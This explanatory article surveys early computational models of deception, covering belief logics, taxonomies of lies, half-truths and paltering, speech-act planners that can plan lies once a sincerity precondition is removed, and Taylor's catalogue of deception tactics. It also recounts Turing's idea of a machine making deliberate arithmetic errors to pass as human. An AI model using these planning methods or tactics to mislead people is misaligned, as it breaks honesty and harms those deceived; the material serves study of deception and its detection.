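# How early agent models planned and recognised deceptive dialogue

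## What does it mean for a program to deceive?

Computational models of deception are programs, or formal theories written with programs in mind, that treat misleading someone as a planned action. Such a program keeps a record of what another agent believes, works out which change in those beliefs would serve its own goals, and chooses what to say or leave unsaid to bring that change about. Other programs work backwards from an utterance to estimate whether the speaker believed it and what the speaker stood to gain. Researchers on planning and dialogue began this work in the late 1970s, and the field stayed small. Castelfranchi and Tan (2002), in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, still counted fewer theories of deception than of trust. It is still unclear whether these methods would catch a deceiver that speaks fluently and never contradicts itself.

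### Beliefs about beliefs

The speaker is the agent that produces an utterance, and the hearer is the agent whose beliefs the utterance should change. *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008) defines a belief as an assumption that an agent represents, consciously or not. It defines a goal as a state that regulates what the agent does. When the world differs from that state, the agent acts to bring it about. A program's belief may therefore be only a stored sentence or a probability, and its goal a condition that its planner tries to make true. Whether or not the program believes anything in the human sense, we can say it deceives if it tries to get someone else to accept something different from what it stores as true.

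A short notation helps. Suppose Sam (S) is selling a used car to Hana (H), and let p stand for "the gearbox is sound". B(H, p) means that Hana believes p, and G(S, B(H, p)) means that Sam has the goal that she believe it. Beliefs can have other beliefs as their content:

- B(H, p): Hana believes that the gearbox is sound.
- B(S, B(H, p)): Sam believes that Hana believes this.
- B(H, B(S, B(H, p))): Hana believes that Sam believes that she believes it.

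The second and third lines are nested beliefs, and they can be true even when the first is false. This happens if a mechanic has told Hana that the gearbox slips, but she nods along while Sam praises it. Hana then knows that Sam is mistaken about what she believes. Sam doesn't know this, so she can use it when they bargain.

### Deceiving without saying anything false

To deceive is to act with the aim that another agent hold, or keep, a belief that the deceiver thinks false. A fuller account comes from the Italian researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Isabella Poggi, and Poggi and her later co-authors restate it. An agent deceives another when it has the goal that the other hold a false belief, or lack a true one, on a matter relevant to the other. It must also have the goal that the other not find out about the first goal. And it must do something, or omit something, to that end. With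 q for a truth that Sam would rather keep from Hana, the two goals are:

G(S, not B(H, q))

G(S, not B(H, G(S, not B(H, q))))

Neither line mentions speech, so forging a banknote or hiding a lover in the wardrobe counts as deception. The second line excludes irony, where the speaker says something untrue and wants the hearer to notice. The relevance condition excludes trivial falsehoods. If a hot dog and a hamburger cost the same, a customer who ate the hot dog but tells the cashier it was a hamburger doesn't count as deceiving anyone.

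Poggi and colleagues distinguish six ways to deceive, and the choice among them depends on what the hearer knows or suspects. If Hana knows nothing of the fault, Sam can just keep quiet (omission). If she might see oil under the car, he has to wipe it up (concealment, in their narrower sense of an act that hides something). He can hand her a forged service record (falsification), or blame the noise on a loose exhaust so that she doesn't suspect the gearbox (masking). If she asks outright whether the gearbox slips, he can deny it (negation). If she wrongly guesses that the exhaust is making the noise, he can let her keep believing it (false confirmation). A deceiver therefore needs a fairly detailed model of the hearer's beliefs.

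The account also covers animals. A chameleon's colour misleads predators and prey, but the goal is a biological function that the animal need not represent. A program whose author typed in one false reply is closer to the chameleon than to Sam. The early agent models are like Sam because they represent the goal and plan for it. As a simple example, Poggi and colleagues built an animated character that keeps an internal record of the emotion its situation has triggered and can show a different one on its face. Comparing the recorded emotion with the displayed one is enough to tell whether the character is deceiving, but a person looking at the character can see only the displayed one.

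### One sale, six cases

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines the main kinds of dishonest communication in a modal logic with operators for "believes", "intends" and "communicates to". Its definitions apply to the sale of the car if G replaces the operator for intention. The table adds honest error, for contrast, and paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead.

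| Case | What Sam says | What Sam believes | What Sam wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "The gearbox is sound." | B(S, not p) | G(S, B(H, p)) |
| Bullshit | "The gearbox is sound." | neither B(S, p) nor B(S, not p) | often G(S, B(H, p)), but not always |
| Honest error | "The gearbox is sound." (It is not.) | B(S, p) | G(S, B(H, p)) |
| Concealment | Nothing about the gearbox | B(S, not p) | G(S, not B(H, not p)) |
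| Half-truth | "A garage serviced the gearbox in March." (It did, and warned that it would fail.) | B(S, not p), and that the remark will lead Hana to p | G(S, B(H, p)) |
| Paltering | "I drove it to the coast last week." (He did, and it slipped all the way.) | B(S, not p), and that Hana already believes p | that Hana go on believing p |

In the first three cases, Hana hears the same four words. Sam's state of mind distinguishes a lie from bullshit and from an honest mistake, but Hana cannot observe it directly. Much of the research on recognising deception consists of attempts to infer a speaker's state of mind.

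Whether Sam is lying depends on what he believes about the gearbox, not on its actual condition. If his brother has had it repaired without telling him, Sam's assurance is true, but he is still lying. Poggi and colleagues point out that Ptolemy did not deceive anyone by placing the earth at the centre of the universe, because he believed it was there.

Sakama and colleagues take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and use it for an assertion made without any belief about whether it is true. Their example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good buy and does not much care whether the client agrees. A salesman on commission may also know nothing about his product, but he wants the customer to believe him. Their logic treats this as a separate category, called intentional bullshit.

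Concealment means deceiving by leaving out information that would change the hearer's belief. In Sakama and colleagues' formula, a speaker conceals something by staying silent about it while believing it and intending that the hearer not believe it. Their logic cannot express a duty to disclose, so the same formula covers both a householder who will not tell a burglar where the silver is and a job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record.

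Half-truths have the most complicated formal definition. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, John tells Mary, whom he hopes to marry, that he has a permanent position, but omits that the company is nearly bankrupt. He believes what he says and wants her to believe it. He also expects her to infer that his income is stable, which he thinks is false, and he does not correct the inference. Sakama and colleagues describe paltering as similar, and in most conversations the two coincide. However, the formula for half-truth excludes cases where the speaker thinks the hearer already holds the false belief. A true remark that merely keeps Hana in her error, like the one about the coast, is therefore paltering but does not satisfy the formula for half-truth.

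Lies also take more than one form. Suppose a crime boss tells a man he knows to be an undercover agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He cannot hope that the agent will believe this. He wants the agent to believe that *he* believes it, so his goal contains another level of belief, G(S, B(H, B(S, p))). In other cases the speaker hardly cares whether the hearer believes the statement itself. A woman who falsely tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove wants him to conclude that she cannot talk. Sakama and colleagues call this a lie with an objective. The speaker intends the hearer to believe some further proposition and expects the false statement to bring that about.

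Two of their results bear on detection. The first is that any statement a speaker makes intending the hearer to believe it is sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit, and only one of these. The second is that a half-truth counts as sincere. A hearer who could verify that Sam believes everything he says would therefore rule out lies and bullshit, but could still be deceived by the remark about the garage.

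Sakama and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for dishonesty that succeeds, in line with common usage among philosophers. If Hana sees through Sam's lie, Sam has lied without deceiving her. This definition is inconvenient for a program that has to recognise deception, because an attempt that the program catches in time would not count. Castelfranchi and Poggi define deception by the deceiver's goal. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) likewise defines it as an intention to make another agent believe what the deceiver thinks is false, for the sake of some ulterior goal. These definitions are more useful here because they count attempts as deception.

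### The sincerity assumption

Designers of most systems that converse, with people or with each other, assume that agents assert only what they believe. This sincerity assumption comes partly from speech act theory, which treats an utterance as an action, such as informing or requesting, with conditions and effects. One condition of asserting something is that the speaker believes it. The assumption's second source is the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as cooperation, which includes the maxim that one should not say what one believes to be false.

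Designers had practical reasons to assume cooperation. Nijholt observes in *No Grice* that since the 1970s most researchers on dialogue systems have modelled the information that the partners share, interpreting each new contribution against that record and then updating it. This approach presupposes cooperation. The assumption also made design easier, since computers already struggled with short, task-oriented commands from users who were trying to help.

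In multi-agent systems, where programs by different authors exchange messages, the assumption of sincerity lets a receiver draw conclusions about an unfamiliar sender. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry standards body, wrote this assumption into its library of message types. Under FIPA (2002), an agent that sends an "inform" message with content p must believe p, must intend that the receiver come to believe p, and must not already think that the receiver knows whether p. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes p, but whether the receiver also comes to believe p depends on how far it trusts the sender. The standard notes in a footnote that an agent might have reason to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but it places such cases outside its scope.

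This is a reasonable default. Poggi and colleagues argue that a general practice of deceiving would defeat itself, since nobody would trust anyone and speakers would lose their means of influencing others. But a deceiver relies on the same default. Sarkadi and colleagues state it as a rule: if one agent tells another something, the other will believe it. Their deceiving agent uses the rule to predict what its target will conclude. They then let the target's trust vary. The FIPA conditions are also weaker than they look, since John's announcement to Mary can meet all of them.

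The assumption fails outright where interests conflict. In one of Nijholt's examples, an agent bidding in an online auction will not reveal the price it is prepared to pay. In *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, Castelfranchi also expected some agents to deceive for good reasons. He discussed the case that FIPA set aside, in which an information system misinforms an unauthorised user to protect confidential data.

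### Turing's imitation game

Half a century before the FIPA standard, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a test of machine intelligence in which one player tries to deceive. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's part. The game closely fits Castelfranchi and Poggi's account, because the interrogator knows that one of the two players aims to mislead but not which one.

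It also shows how little the content of a statement may matter. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because flawless arithmetic would give it away. A machine that knew the right total and gave this answer would be asserting something it believed false. It would need the interrogator to reason that anyone who believes such a sum must be human, but not to accept the sum, so the answer would be a lie with an objective. The pause serves the same purpose without asserting anything.

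Turing thinks the honest player's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but this doesn't help her, since the man can type the same words.

### From planned speech to inferred motives

Research on programs that deceive grew out of research on programs that plan. In 1979 Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault described speech acts in the format that planning programs used for physical actions. Each act had preconditions and lists of the facts it would add and delete. In the version that Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) teach, a precondition of a request is that the speaker believes the hearer can do what the speaker wants. A program could now plan what to say in order to change another agent's beliefs. During the same years and into the 1980s, other researchers wrote programs whose story characters pursued conflicting goals. They also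 studied counterplanning, which is obstructing an opponent's plan, and giving false information is an obvious way to do that.

In the 1990s researchers turned to the hearer. Those working on belief ascription studied how a program should attribute beliefs to a speaker, by default unless contrary evidence blocks the attribution, and how it could then tell a lie from a mistake. Around 2000 researchers began to use probabilities. In *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) explicitly challenged the sincerity assumption and built a simulator, Mouth of Truth, which chose deceptive messages in a simplified imitation game. In the 2010s Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell studied the speaker's motive. When their hearer meets a statement that contradicts something it believes, it searches for an ulterior motive that could have led the speaker to make it. An ulterior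 motive here is a goal ranked above the norm of saying only what one believes.

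## How can a program that plans speech acts come to plan a lie?

A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. It stores each kind of action as an operator, with its preconditions and effects. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) wrote operators for requesting and informing. An operator for informing changes the planner's record of what the hearer believes, just as an operator for moving changes its record of where someone is. Anything not listed in an operator's effects stays the same.

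Cohen and Perrault confined themselves to conversations in which the partners cooperate on a task, such as buying something, and their operators describe honest speakers. But they did work out how much nesting of beliefs a liar would need. Sam needs two levels to disagree with Hana, since he must represent her belief as well as his own. To lie to her successfully he needs three. He must believe one thing while believing that she believes that he believes the opposite:

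B(S, not p) and B(S, B(H, B(S, p)))

If Hana thinks that he has lied, she needs four. Cohen and Perrault saw no point at which the nesting had to stop.

### The inform operator

For Sam telling Hana that the gearbox is sound, the first version of their operator INFORM reads:

- Applicability precondition: B(S, p).
- Want precondition: Sam believes that he wants to perform this act of informing.
- Effect: B(H, B(S, p)).

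The effect does not include B(H, p), because Hana may understand Sam and still not believe him. A second operator, CONVINCE, has the precondition B(H, B(S, p)) and the effect B(H, p), so Hana accepts whatever she thinks Sam believes. Cohen and Perrault admitted that this was too simple, since Hana might first want Sam's reasons, and then the reasons for those reasons. They hoped that a better version of CONVINCE would let a program plan persuasive arguments.

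The planner reasons backwards from the goal. Suppose Sam wants Hana to believe p.

1. CONVINCE has B(H, p) as its effect, so the planner puts it in the plan. The precondition of CONVINCE, B(H, B(S, p)), becomes the next goal.
2. INFORM has B(H, B(S, p)) as its effect, so the planner adds INFORM.
3. The want precondition holds automatically, because the act is already part of Sam's own plan.
4. The planner checks B(S, p). If Sam believes that the gearbox is sound, the plan is complete and he can speak.

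If Sam believes that the gearbox slips, only the last check fails. The planner can treat an unmet precondition as a new goal, so it might have Sam repair the gearbox before he speaks. To make it plan a lie instead, a programmer only has to delete B(S, p) from the list of preconditions. The planner still derives B(H, B(S, p)) from INFORM and B(H, p) from CONVINCE, since neither derivation uses the deleted condition. Neither effect changes Sam's own belief about the gearbox, so B(S, not p) still holds and Sam ends up in the three-level state that a successful lie requires.

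However, B(S, p) was the only condition that kept the program from planning lies. With it deleted, a true statement and a false one that serve the same goal are equally good plans.

### Deceiving with the condition in place

A planner can still deceive under the first version of INFORM, which requires the speaker to believe p, because the speaker need not be the agent who makes the plan. Suppose Sam thinks the gearbox is faulty, but his brother thinks it is sound. Sam asks his brother to tell Hana that it is sound. The brother satisfies B(brother, p), and Sam only has to believe that he does. Sam's plan can then meet every precondition and still give Hana a belief he thinks is false.

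Cohen and Perrault later changed the operator for a different reason. The first version required a planner to know the beliefs of any intermediary in advance, but a parent should be able to send a child to tell someone that the key is in the closet without first believing that the child thinks it is there. They replaced "the speaker believes p" with p, which the program checks against the planner's own beliefs. This happens to rule out the plan with the brother, because Sam does not believe p. Cohen and Perrault also noted that a messenger who passes on a statement without believing it can be accused of insincerity, since hearers may assume that speakers think the preconditions of their speech acts hold.

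The revised operator still permits half-truths. Let q be "a garage serviced the gearbox in March", and suppose Hana believes that a gearbox is sound if a garage has serviced it recently. In Cohen and Perrault's logic, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so once Hana accepts q, she also believes p. Sam knows that q is true, so the operator allows him to inform her of it. A planner that traces such consequences can mislead her without violating any condition on informing.

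### Why fixed effects were not enough

The operators had a stranger flaw, which Cohen and Perrault mention in a footnote. CONVINCE applies to any pair of agents, so it also works from hearer to speaker. Suppose Sam lies to Hana that p, she nods, and he now believes that she believes p. That belief, B(S, B(H, p)), is the precondition for Hana to convince Sam, and the effect is B(S, p). Sam can therefore come to believe his own lie because he thinks Hana believes it. Cohen and Perrault traced the problem to the program's failure to record why an agent holds a belief. If it recorded that Hana believes p only because Sam said so, it could avoid treating her belief as evidence for him.

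The effect of INFORM was also a problem, because it holds every time, even if Hana has caught Sam lying and does not think that he believes p. Later researchers tried weaker effects, such as the hearer believing that the speaker wants her to believe p. Appelt and Konolige, in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts* (1988), argued that no fixed effect of this kind could work, because someone can always construct a case in which it fails. The effect of an utterance depends on what both parties did and did not believe beforehand.

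Perrault turned the effects of speech acts into defaults, which hold unless something contradicts them. Perrault's short position paper, *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse*, explains why. Certain sentences conventionally convey certain states of mind, but a speaker can use them without being in those states. Defaults can represent the convention and still give the right results for irony and insincerity. Perrault published the full theory in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory* in 1990, after Appelt and Konolige had criticised it.

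### Perrault's five rules

Perrault used Raymond Reiter's default logic. A default P ⇒ Q lets a reasoner conclude Q from P if Q is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. An ordinary implication, P → Q, lacks this condition. In the logic of belief that Perrault adopted, agents can hold false beliefs but not contradictory ones, and they always know what they do and do not believe. Beliefs are also indexed by time. Below, B₀ marks a belief at the moment Sam speaks and B₁ a belief just afterwards, while x and y stand for any two agents.

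- Persistence: B₁(x, B₀(x, P)) → B₁(x, P). An agent that remembers believing P still believes it.
- Memory: B₀(x, P) → B₁(x, B₀(x, P)). Agents remember what they believed.
- Observability: if x does something and y observes x doing it, y afterwards believes that x did it.
- Belief transfer: B₁(x, B₁(y, P)) ⇒ B₁(x, P). An agent who thinks that someone else believes P comes to believe P too, by default.
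- The declarative rule: if x utters P at time 0, then by default B₀(x, P). Speakers normally believe what they assert.

One further provision lets agents apply defaults to each other. Whenever P ⇒ Q is a default, so is B(x, P) ⇒ B(x, Q).

The declarative rule restates the sincerity assumption, and belief transfer replaces CONVINCE. Contrary evidence can now override both.

### An undetected lie

Sam believes the gearbox slips, so B₀(S, not p). He says, "The gearbox is sound." Hana, who hears him, has no opinion about the gearbox and no reason to suspect him. Her beliefs develop as follows.

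1. By observability, B₁(H, Sam uttered p).
2. By the declarative rule, which she applies to Sam, B₁(H, B₀(S, p)). Nothing else that she believes contradicts this.
3. By memory and persistence, which she takes to hold for him as they do for everyone, B₁(H, B₁(S, p)). She assumes that he has not changed his mind in the last second.
4. By belief transfer, B₁(H, p).

Every line of the derivation would be the same if Sam were telling the truth. Appelt and Konolige write in their summary of the theory that a hearer who does not recognise the lie ends up with exactly the beliefs that a true statement would have given her.

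The declarative rule suggests that Sam believes p, but this default gives way because he already believes not p and cannot hold both. By memory and persistence, he still believes not p after speaking. If he saw that Hana was listening, he can reproduce her reasoning and conclude that she now believes p, written B₁(S, B₁(H, p)). Belief transfer then suggests that he should adopt p from her. In the older theory, this step made the liar believe his own lie. Here it fails because p contradicts B₁(S, not p), which persistence has preserved. Sam therefore knows that he has misled Hana and does not come to believe p himself.

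Persistence protects Sam's existing beliefs, but it protects everyone else's too. If a mechanic has already told Hana that the gearbox slips, she believes not p before Sam speaks and must go on believing it afterwards, so belief transfer fails for her as well. She still concludes that Sam believes p, and so takes him to be mistaken. But she would reason in the same way if the mechanic were wrong and Sam were honestly trying to correct her. Traum (1991), in *Towards a Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, considered the theory's main fault to be that agents can acquire new beliefs but can never give up old ones. Perrault himself called his treatment of belief revision a limited solution. The theory can model a lie to someone who has no view on the matter, but not one that changes her mind.

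### A speaker with no opinion

Appelt and Konolige found a worse problem. Suppose Sam bought the car yesterday and doesn't know whether the gearbox is sound, so he believes neither p nor not p. He tells Hana it is sound anyway, as a salesman on commission might do with a product he knows nothing about.

1. Hana reasons just as before and comes to believe p.
2. Sam, who saw her listening, concludes B₁(S, B₁(H, p)).
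3. Belief transfer suggests B₁(S, p). The default goes through unless this conflicts with something Sam already believes, or with the fact that he lacks the belief now.
4. At time 0 he knew that he did not believe p, because agents in this logic always know such things about themselves. By memory and persistence, he still knows afterwards that he did not believe p then: B₁(S, not B₀(S, p)).
5. That is no obstacle. A person can easily have had no opinion a moment ago and have one now.
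6. So the default goes through, and B₁(S, p).

Sam has come to believe his own claim about the gearbox by telling it to a stranger. The liar avoided this because he already held a contrary belief, which persisted. Sam had no belief either way, and no rule makes ignorance persist.

Adding a rule that agents who lack a belief go on lacking it would not help, because Hana could then never learn anything from anyone. The other possibility is to let more kinds of evidence defeat the defaults, but this means giving up the simple form that all of Perrault's defaults share. That form guarantees that the rules have at least one consistent set of conclusions. Reiter's more general defaults don't guarantee this, and according to Appelt and Konolige they have no proof procedure either.

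Belief transfer would be hard to implement even without this objection. If a program uses the rule backwards to find out whether Sam believes p, it must check whether Sam believes that Hana believes p. The rule applies to that question too, so the search may never end. Using the rule forwards means going through everything each agent believes about the other, most of which is irrelevant to the conversation.

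### Evidence below, defaults above

Appelt and Konolige rebuilt the theory so that some information takes precedence over other information. They used a logic Konolige devised, which divides a reasoner's information into layers. Conclusions pass from lower layers to higher ones, and a rule in a higher layer can depend on what a lower layer does or does not contain.

They illustrate the layering with a penguin. The bottom layer holds the facts that the animal is a penguin and a bird. The middle layer holds the rule that penguins do not fly, unless the bottom layer shows that this one does. The top layer holds the rule that birds fly, unless a lower layer shows that this one does not. The middle rule yields the conclusion that the penguin does not fly, which passes upwards and blocks the rule about birds. The more specific rule takes precedence because it sits lower. Any such arrangement of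 layers yields exactly one set of conclusions, whereas Reiter's logic can yield several rival sets.

For speech acts, layer 0 contains the strongest evidence about what the speaker and hearer believe after the utterance. Layer 1 contains the defaults about what the utterance does to them, and these defaults differ for the two parties. If Sam utters p, then:

- Sam believes p, unless layer 0 says that he does not.
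- Hana believes p, unless layer 0 says that she does not, or that she believes Sam does not believe p, or that she believes he never meant her to believe it.

The last exception in Hana's rule is for cases such as testing a microphone.

Belief transfer no longer occurs. Hana's new belief comes from the utterance and does not influence Sam's. The split also lets Appelt and Konolige make ignorance persist for only one party, which Perrault could not do. Because speaking should never change the speaker's mind about what he asserts, they place Sam's lack of opinion in layer 0, where it stops him from acquiring a belief by speaking. They do not carry Hana's lack of opinion over in the same way, so she can still learn.

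The table applies the two rules to the sale. Appelt and Konolige work through the cases where there is no evidence, where the speaker is undecided and where the hearer holds a contrary belief. The results for the lies follow from the same rules.

| What layer 0 contains | Sam afterwards | Hana afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | believes p | believes p |
| Sam has no view on p | has no view on p | believes p |
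| Sam believes not p | believes not p | believes p |
| Sam believes not p, and Hana believes that he does not believe p | believes not p | does not come to believe p |
| Hana firmly believes not p | believes p | believes not p |

Hana's contrary belief counts as firm because the designer has placed it in layer 0. If she holds it only weakly, the designer can put it above layer 1 instead, and Sam's statement will then override it. The theory can therefore represent a lie that changes someone's mind. It does not determine which beliefs are weak enough for this. Appelt and Konolige left that open because they wanted a framework that would accommodate different policies for revising beliefs.

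Knowledge that the speaker is lying enters at layer 0. In the third row of the table, layer 0 contains the fact that Sam does not believe what he says, which affects only the rule for Sam. To protect Hana, layer 0 must contain her belief that he does not believe it. The same entry protects her against a speaker who has no view on p, since he does not believe p either. It does not change her opinion of the gearbox, because a liar's own beliefs about the car may be wrong.

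Speakers sometimes supply this entry themselves. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked which verbs can perform the act they name, as "promise" does in "I promise". Traum's later survey, *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*, reports their explanation that "I lie to you that the gearbox is sound" is not a way of lying because naming the act defeats its purpose. In the layered theory, the announcement would give Hana the crucial belief before the default could operate.

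Higher layers apply the same pattern to nested beliefs, such as what Sam thinks Hana thinks he believes. Appelt and Konolige make the simplest assumption, that each party expects the other to reason by the same defaults. A liar can then use the ordinary theory of informing to predict his effect on the hearer. If Hana ranks her evidence differently than Sam expects, his prediction fails and the lie may fail too. Appelt and Konolige implemented the theory as part of GENESYS, a system for planning utterances.

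Traum thought that the new version had lost the simplicity of Perrault's. He also found it hard to tell whether it describes a conversation as an ideal observer would see it or as one of the participants does. This ambiguity is serious for recognising lies. An observer who knows what both participants believe can write "Sam believes not p" in layer 0, but Hana has no direct access to Sam's beliefs. If she has no evidence about Sam, she cannot tell the top three rows of the table apart.

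### What the rules cannot decide

A planner can use these theories to predict what a lie would do, but they give it almost no basis for choosing which lie to tell. Cohen and Perrault deliberately limited their theory to describing which plans are possible, and left how a speaker chooses among them to a separate theory. Sam could tell Hana that the gearbox is sound, that he replaced it last month, or that this model always makes that noise. The operators do not rank these claims by how likely she is to believe them or how easily she could check them.

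The defaults are even less discriminating, because they test only for consistency. Hana accepts any statement that doesn't contradict her beliefs, however improbable it is. Sam could claim that the gearbox came out of a racing car, and this would work as well as a modest assurance. A planner that relied on these rules would therefore not favour plausible lies over implausible ones. De Rosis and colleagues later gave their simulator probabilities so that it could compare candidate messages.

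Under these rules, Hana's conclusions depend only on the words she hears and what she believed beforehand, not on what Sam really believes about the gearbox. If his words and her prior beliefs are the same, she must reach the same conclusions whether he is lying or not. She can tell the difference only if she already has some evidence about him or if his statement conflicts with something she knows. Appelt and Konolige allow for such evidence but give no method of finding it. Later work on ascription replaced the fixed effects of utterances with rules for deciding what to believe about the speaker.

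## How did early programs and plan analyses build a deception in several steps?

The operators for informing and convincing produce short plans, in which Sam says p because he wants Hana to believe p. Many deceptions are less direct. The deceiver wants someone to do something, and looks for a false belief, perhaps about an unrelated matter, that will lead them to do it. Some of the first careful work on such plans came from the study of stories. Bruce and Newman (1978), in *Interacting Plans*, developed a notation for plans that affect one another, and Bruce applied it to a children's fable in *Analysis of Interacting Plans as a Guide to the Understanding of Story* (1979). This was a method of analysis rather than a program, so a person had to read the story and draw the diagrams.

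### A plan for someone else to believe

In the fable, a rooster and a dog spend the night in the woods, the rooster in a treetop and the dog in the hollow trunk below. A fox hears the rooster crow in the morning and decides to eat him, so he praises the rooster's singing and invites him home for breakfast. The rooster agrees to go if his friend can come too. He says the friend is asleep in the hollow tree and the fox must wake him. The fox expects a second rooster and puts his head into the trunk, where the dog catches him by the nose.

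Bruce gives each character a separate belief space, which contains that character's view of the situation, including what he thinks the other believes. Part of this space is a mutual belief space, which contains what the character thinks they both accept. Bruce calls an activity such as sharing breakfast a social episode, in which each participant has a role that both understand. An episode usually starts with a speech act, such as an invitation, and exists once both participants intend to keep it going.

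If nobody is deceiving anyone, the two characters' versions of the episode coincide. The fox, however, has what Bruce calls a virtual plan. This is a plan that one character wants another to believe in but does not intend to carry out as a whole. Some of its steps may still be real, and the fox's plan depends on one of them:

1. He wants to eat the rooster, so he needs the rooster near him.
2. The rooster must therefore leave the tree, and the fox has to make him want to.
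3. A guest who accepts an invitation to breakfast leaves home, goes to the host's house and eats. For this guest, the first step is leaving the tree.
4. The fox flatters the rooster to seem friendly, and then invites him.

In Bruce's general version of the tactic, a deceiver who wants someone to do A convinces them that he is friendly, then asks either for A or for a larger activity B that includes A. Here A is leaving the tree and B is having breakfast together. Asking for B makes A look harmless. The fox also has little to explain, because the rooster already knows what guests do. Bruce concludes that a virtual plan should resemble ordinary social life as closely as possible.

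### The rooster pretends to be fooled

The rooster sees through the invitation. If e stands for "the fox means to eat the rooster", F for the fox and R for the rooster, the important beliefs are:

- B(R, e): the rooster knows what the fox is planning.
- B(F, not B(R, e)): the fox thinks that he doesn't know.
- B(R, B(F, not B(R, e))): the rooster knows that the fox thinks so.

The third belief allows what Bruce calls double deception, in which a character deceives another by pretending to be deceived. If the rooster refused, the fox would probably try something else. The rooster also cannot openly interfere with the real plan, because he is not supposed to know about it, so he changes the virtual plan instead. He asks to bring a friend, which is normal for a guest and gives the greedy fox a reason to go to the trunk. The request also reassures the fox that his trick is working.

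The rooster hardly needs to lie. He truthfully says that he has a friend in the hollow tree but doesn't mention that the friend is a dog, and the fox draws the false conclusion himself. This is paltering, although the rooster is insincere when he accepts the invitation.

Some children understood the story differently. They took the rooster for a fool who survived by luck, and one ten-year-old cited roosters' pointed heads as evidence. Every line of the dialogue fits both readings. Which one a reader chooses depends on whether they think the rooster knows that foxes eat roosters and uses this knowledge in his plan. Bruce calls this a critical belief. If the rooster doesn't know, he is being honest with the fox, and his friend just happens to be a dog. Bruce found that children's experience of other fables about foxes affected which reading they chose, so they were using evidence from outside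 the conversation.

The notation becomes awkward with more than two characters, and each change of belief needs a new set of diagrams. Bruce also acknowledged that the notation shows a finished plan but only sketches how a character arrives at one. A programmer who wanted a program to invent the breakfast invitation would have to supply that process.

### Counterplanning

Gregory Taylor of the University of California, Irvine, tried to supply it. *Intent to Deceive* (Taylor, 1984) starts from counterplanning, which Jaime Carbonell had studied in a 1979 doctoral thesis at Yale. Carbonell looked at situations where several parties try to block one another's plans while advancing their own.

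In Taylor's main example, John and his sister Mary want to watch different programmes at the same time on their only television. John threatens to hit Mary unless she gives in. She tells their mother, who sends him to his room. By threatening Mary, John revealed exactly what he was planning, so she knew how to stop it.

In a second version, John mentions that he has seen several girls going to the theatre, where the actor Robert Redford is making an appearance. Mary leaves at once and John watches his programme. Taylor defines deception as a plan in which the planner deliberately does not communicate his intentions, so that the other person counterplans against the wrong thing or not at all. It works best when the other person wrongly believes that the planner wishes her well.

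### Changing the goal

Taylor builds a deception from two components. A deception type, or d-type, replaces the deceiver's current goal with another goal that would help achieve the original one. An enablement type, or e-type, gives the deceived person a reason to believe whatever falsehood the plan requires. Taylor divides d-types into four classes, numbering eight types in the first three and only sketching the fourth.

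| Class | D-type | What the deceiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove a precondition | 1. Object | Makes you believe that something you need lacks a property you want | "The pie is rotten" |
| 1 | 2. Simple precondition | Removes your control of an object, your presence at a place or your knowledge of a simple fact | Getting Mary away from the television |
| 2. Hide an action in a larger one | 3. Challenge | Uses reverse psychology to make you prove yourself | A mother bets that her son can't empty the trash with one arm |
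| 2 | 4. Demonstration | Asks you openly to show what you can do | Asking a bird to sing |
| 2 | 5. Common context | Starts a familiar activity that includes the wanted action | The fox's breakfast |
| 2 | 6. Better goal | Offers you something less usual that matters more to you than your present goal | Seeing Robert Redford |
| 3. Distract | 7. Attract attention | Points out an easy opportunity | Money on the ground |
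| 3 | 8. Crisis | Warns you of a threat to something vital | A danger to your health |

The first class makes the other person's plan fail, preferably by undoing a precondition that is hard to restore. Type 2 is especially useful because almost every plan requires being somewhere, controlling something or knowing some simple fact. When the deceiver interferes with one of these, the other person may not connect it with the dispute.

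In the second class, the deceiver works in the opposite direction, starting with a small action that he wants from the other person and looking for a larger activity that contains it. Type 5 closely matches the fox's plan, since the deceiver goes along with the familiar activity only until he has what he wants. The third class relies on urgency. For example, someone who sees money on the ground puts off what she was doing without weighing one against the other.

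In the fourth class, the deceiver invents a false relationship between goals. For example, a man is spraying his garden with pesticide, and his wife dislikes chemicals. She tells him that she knows from biology that pesticides kill cats, and that she is thinking of getting a cat. He stops because spraying now seems to conflict with something he cares about more. The deceiver can also go through what seem to be all the ways of achieving a goal and show that each is hopeless, while leaving out one that would work. Taylor expected this class always to need more work because it contained the most complicated cases.

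### Making the false fact believable

D-types change the goal, but the deceiver still has to get the other person to believe something. Taylor lists five e-types for this:

1. Others say or do: the deceiver reports that other people believe the claim or are acting on it.
2. Compliment: he flatters the other person, compares her favourably with an enemy or blames her enemies for her recent failures.
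3. Favour: he helps her with a goal that she is pursuing or has given up, such as some calculus problems.
4. Knowledge and experience: he claims expertise. For instance, he says that he took a class on televisions and that this one is broken, when he has only unplugged it.
5. Specific details of an experience: he "proves" that something happened to him by supplying details. In Taylor's example, a woman carries a locket with a picture of a man to whom she claims she was once engaged.

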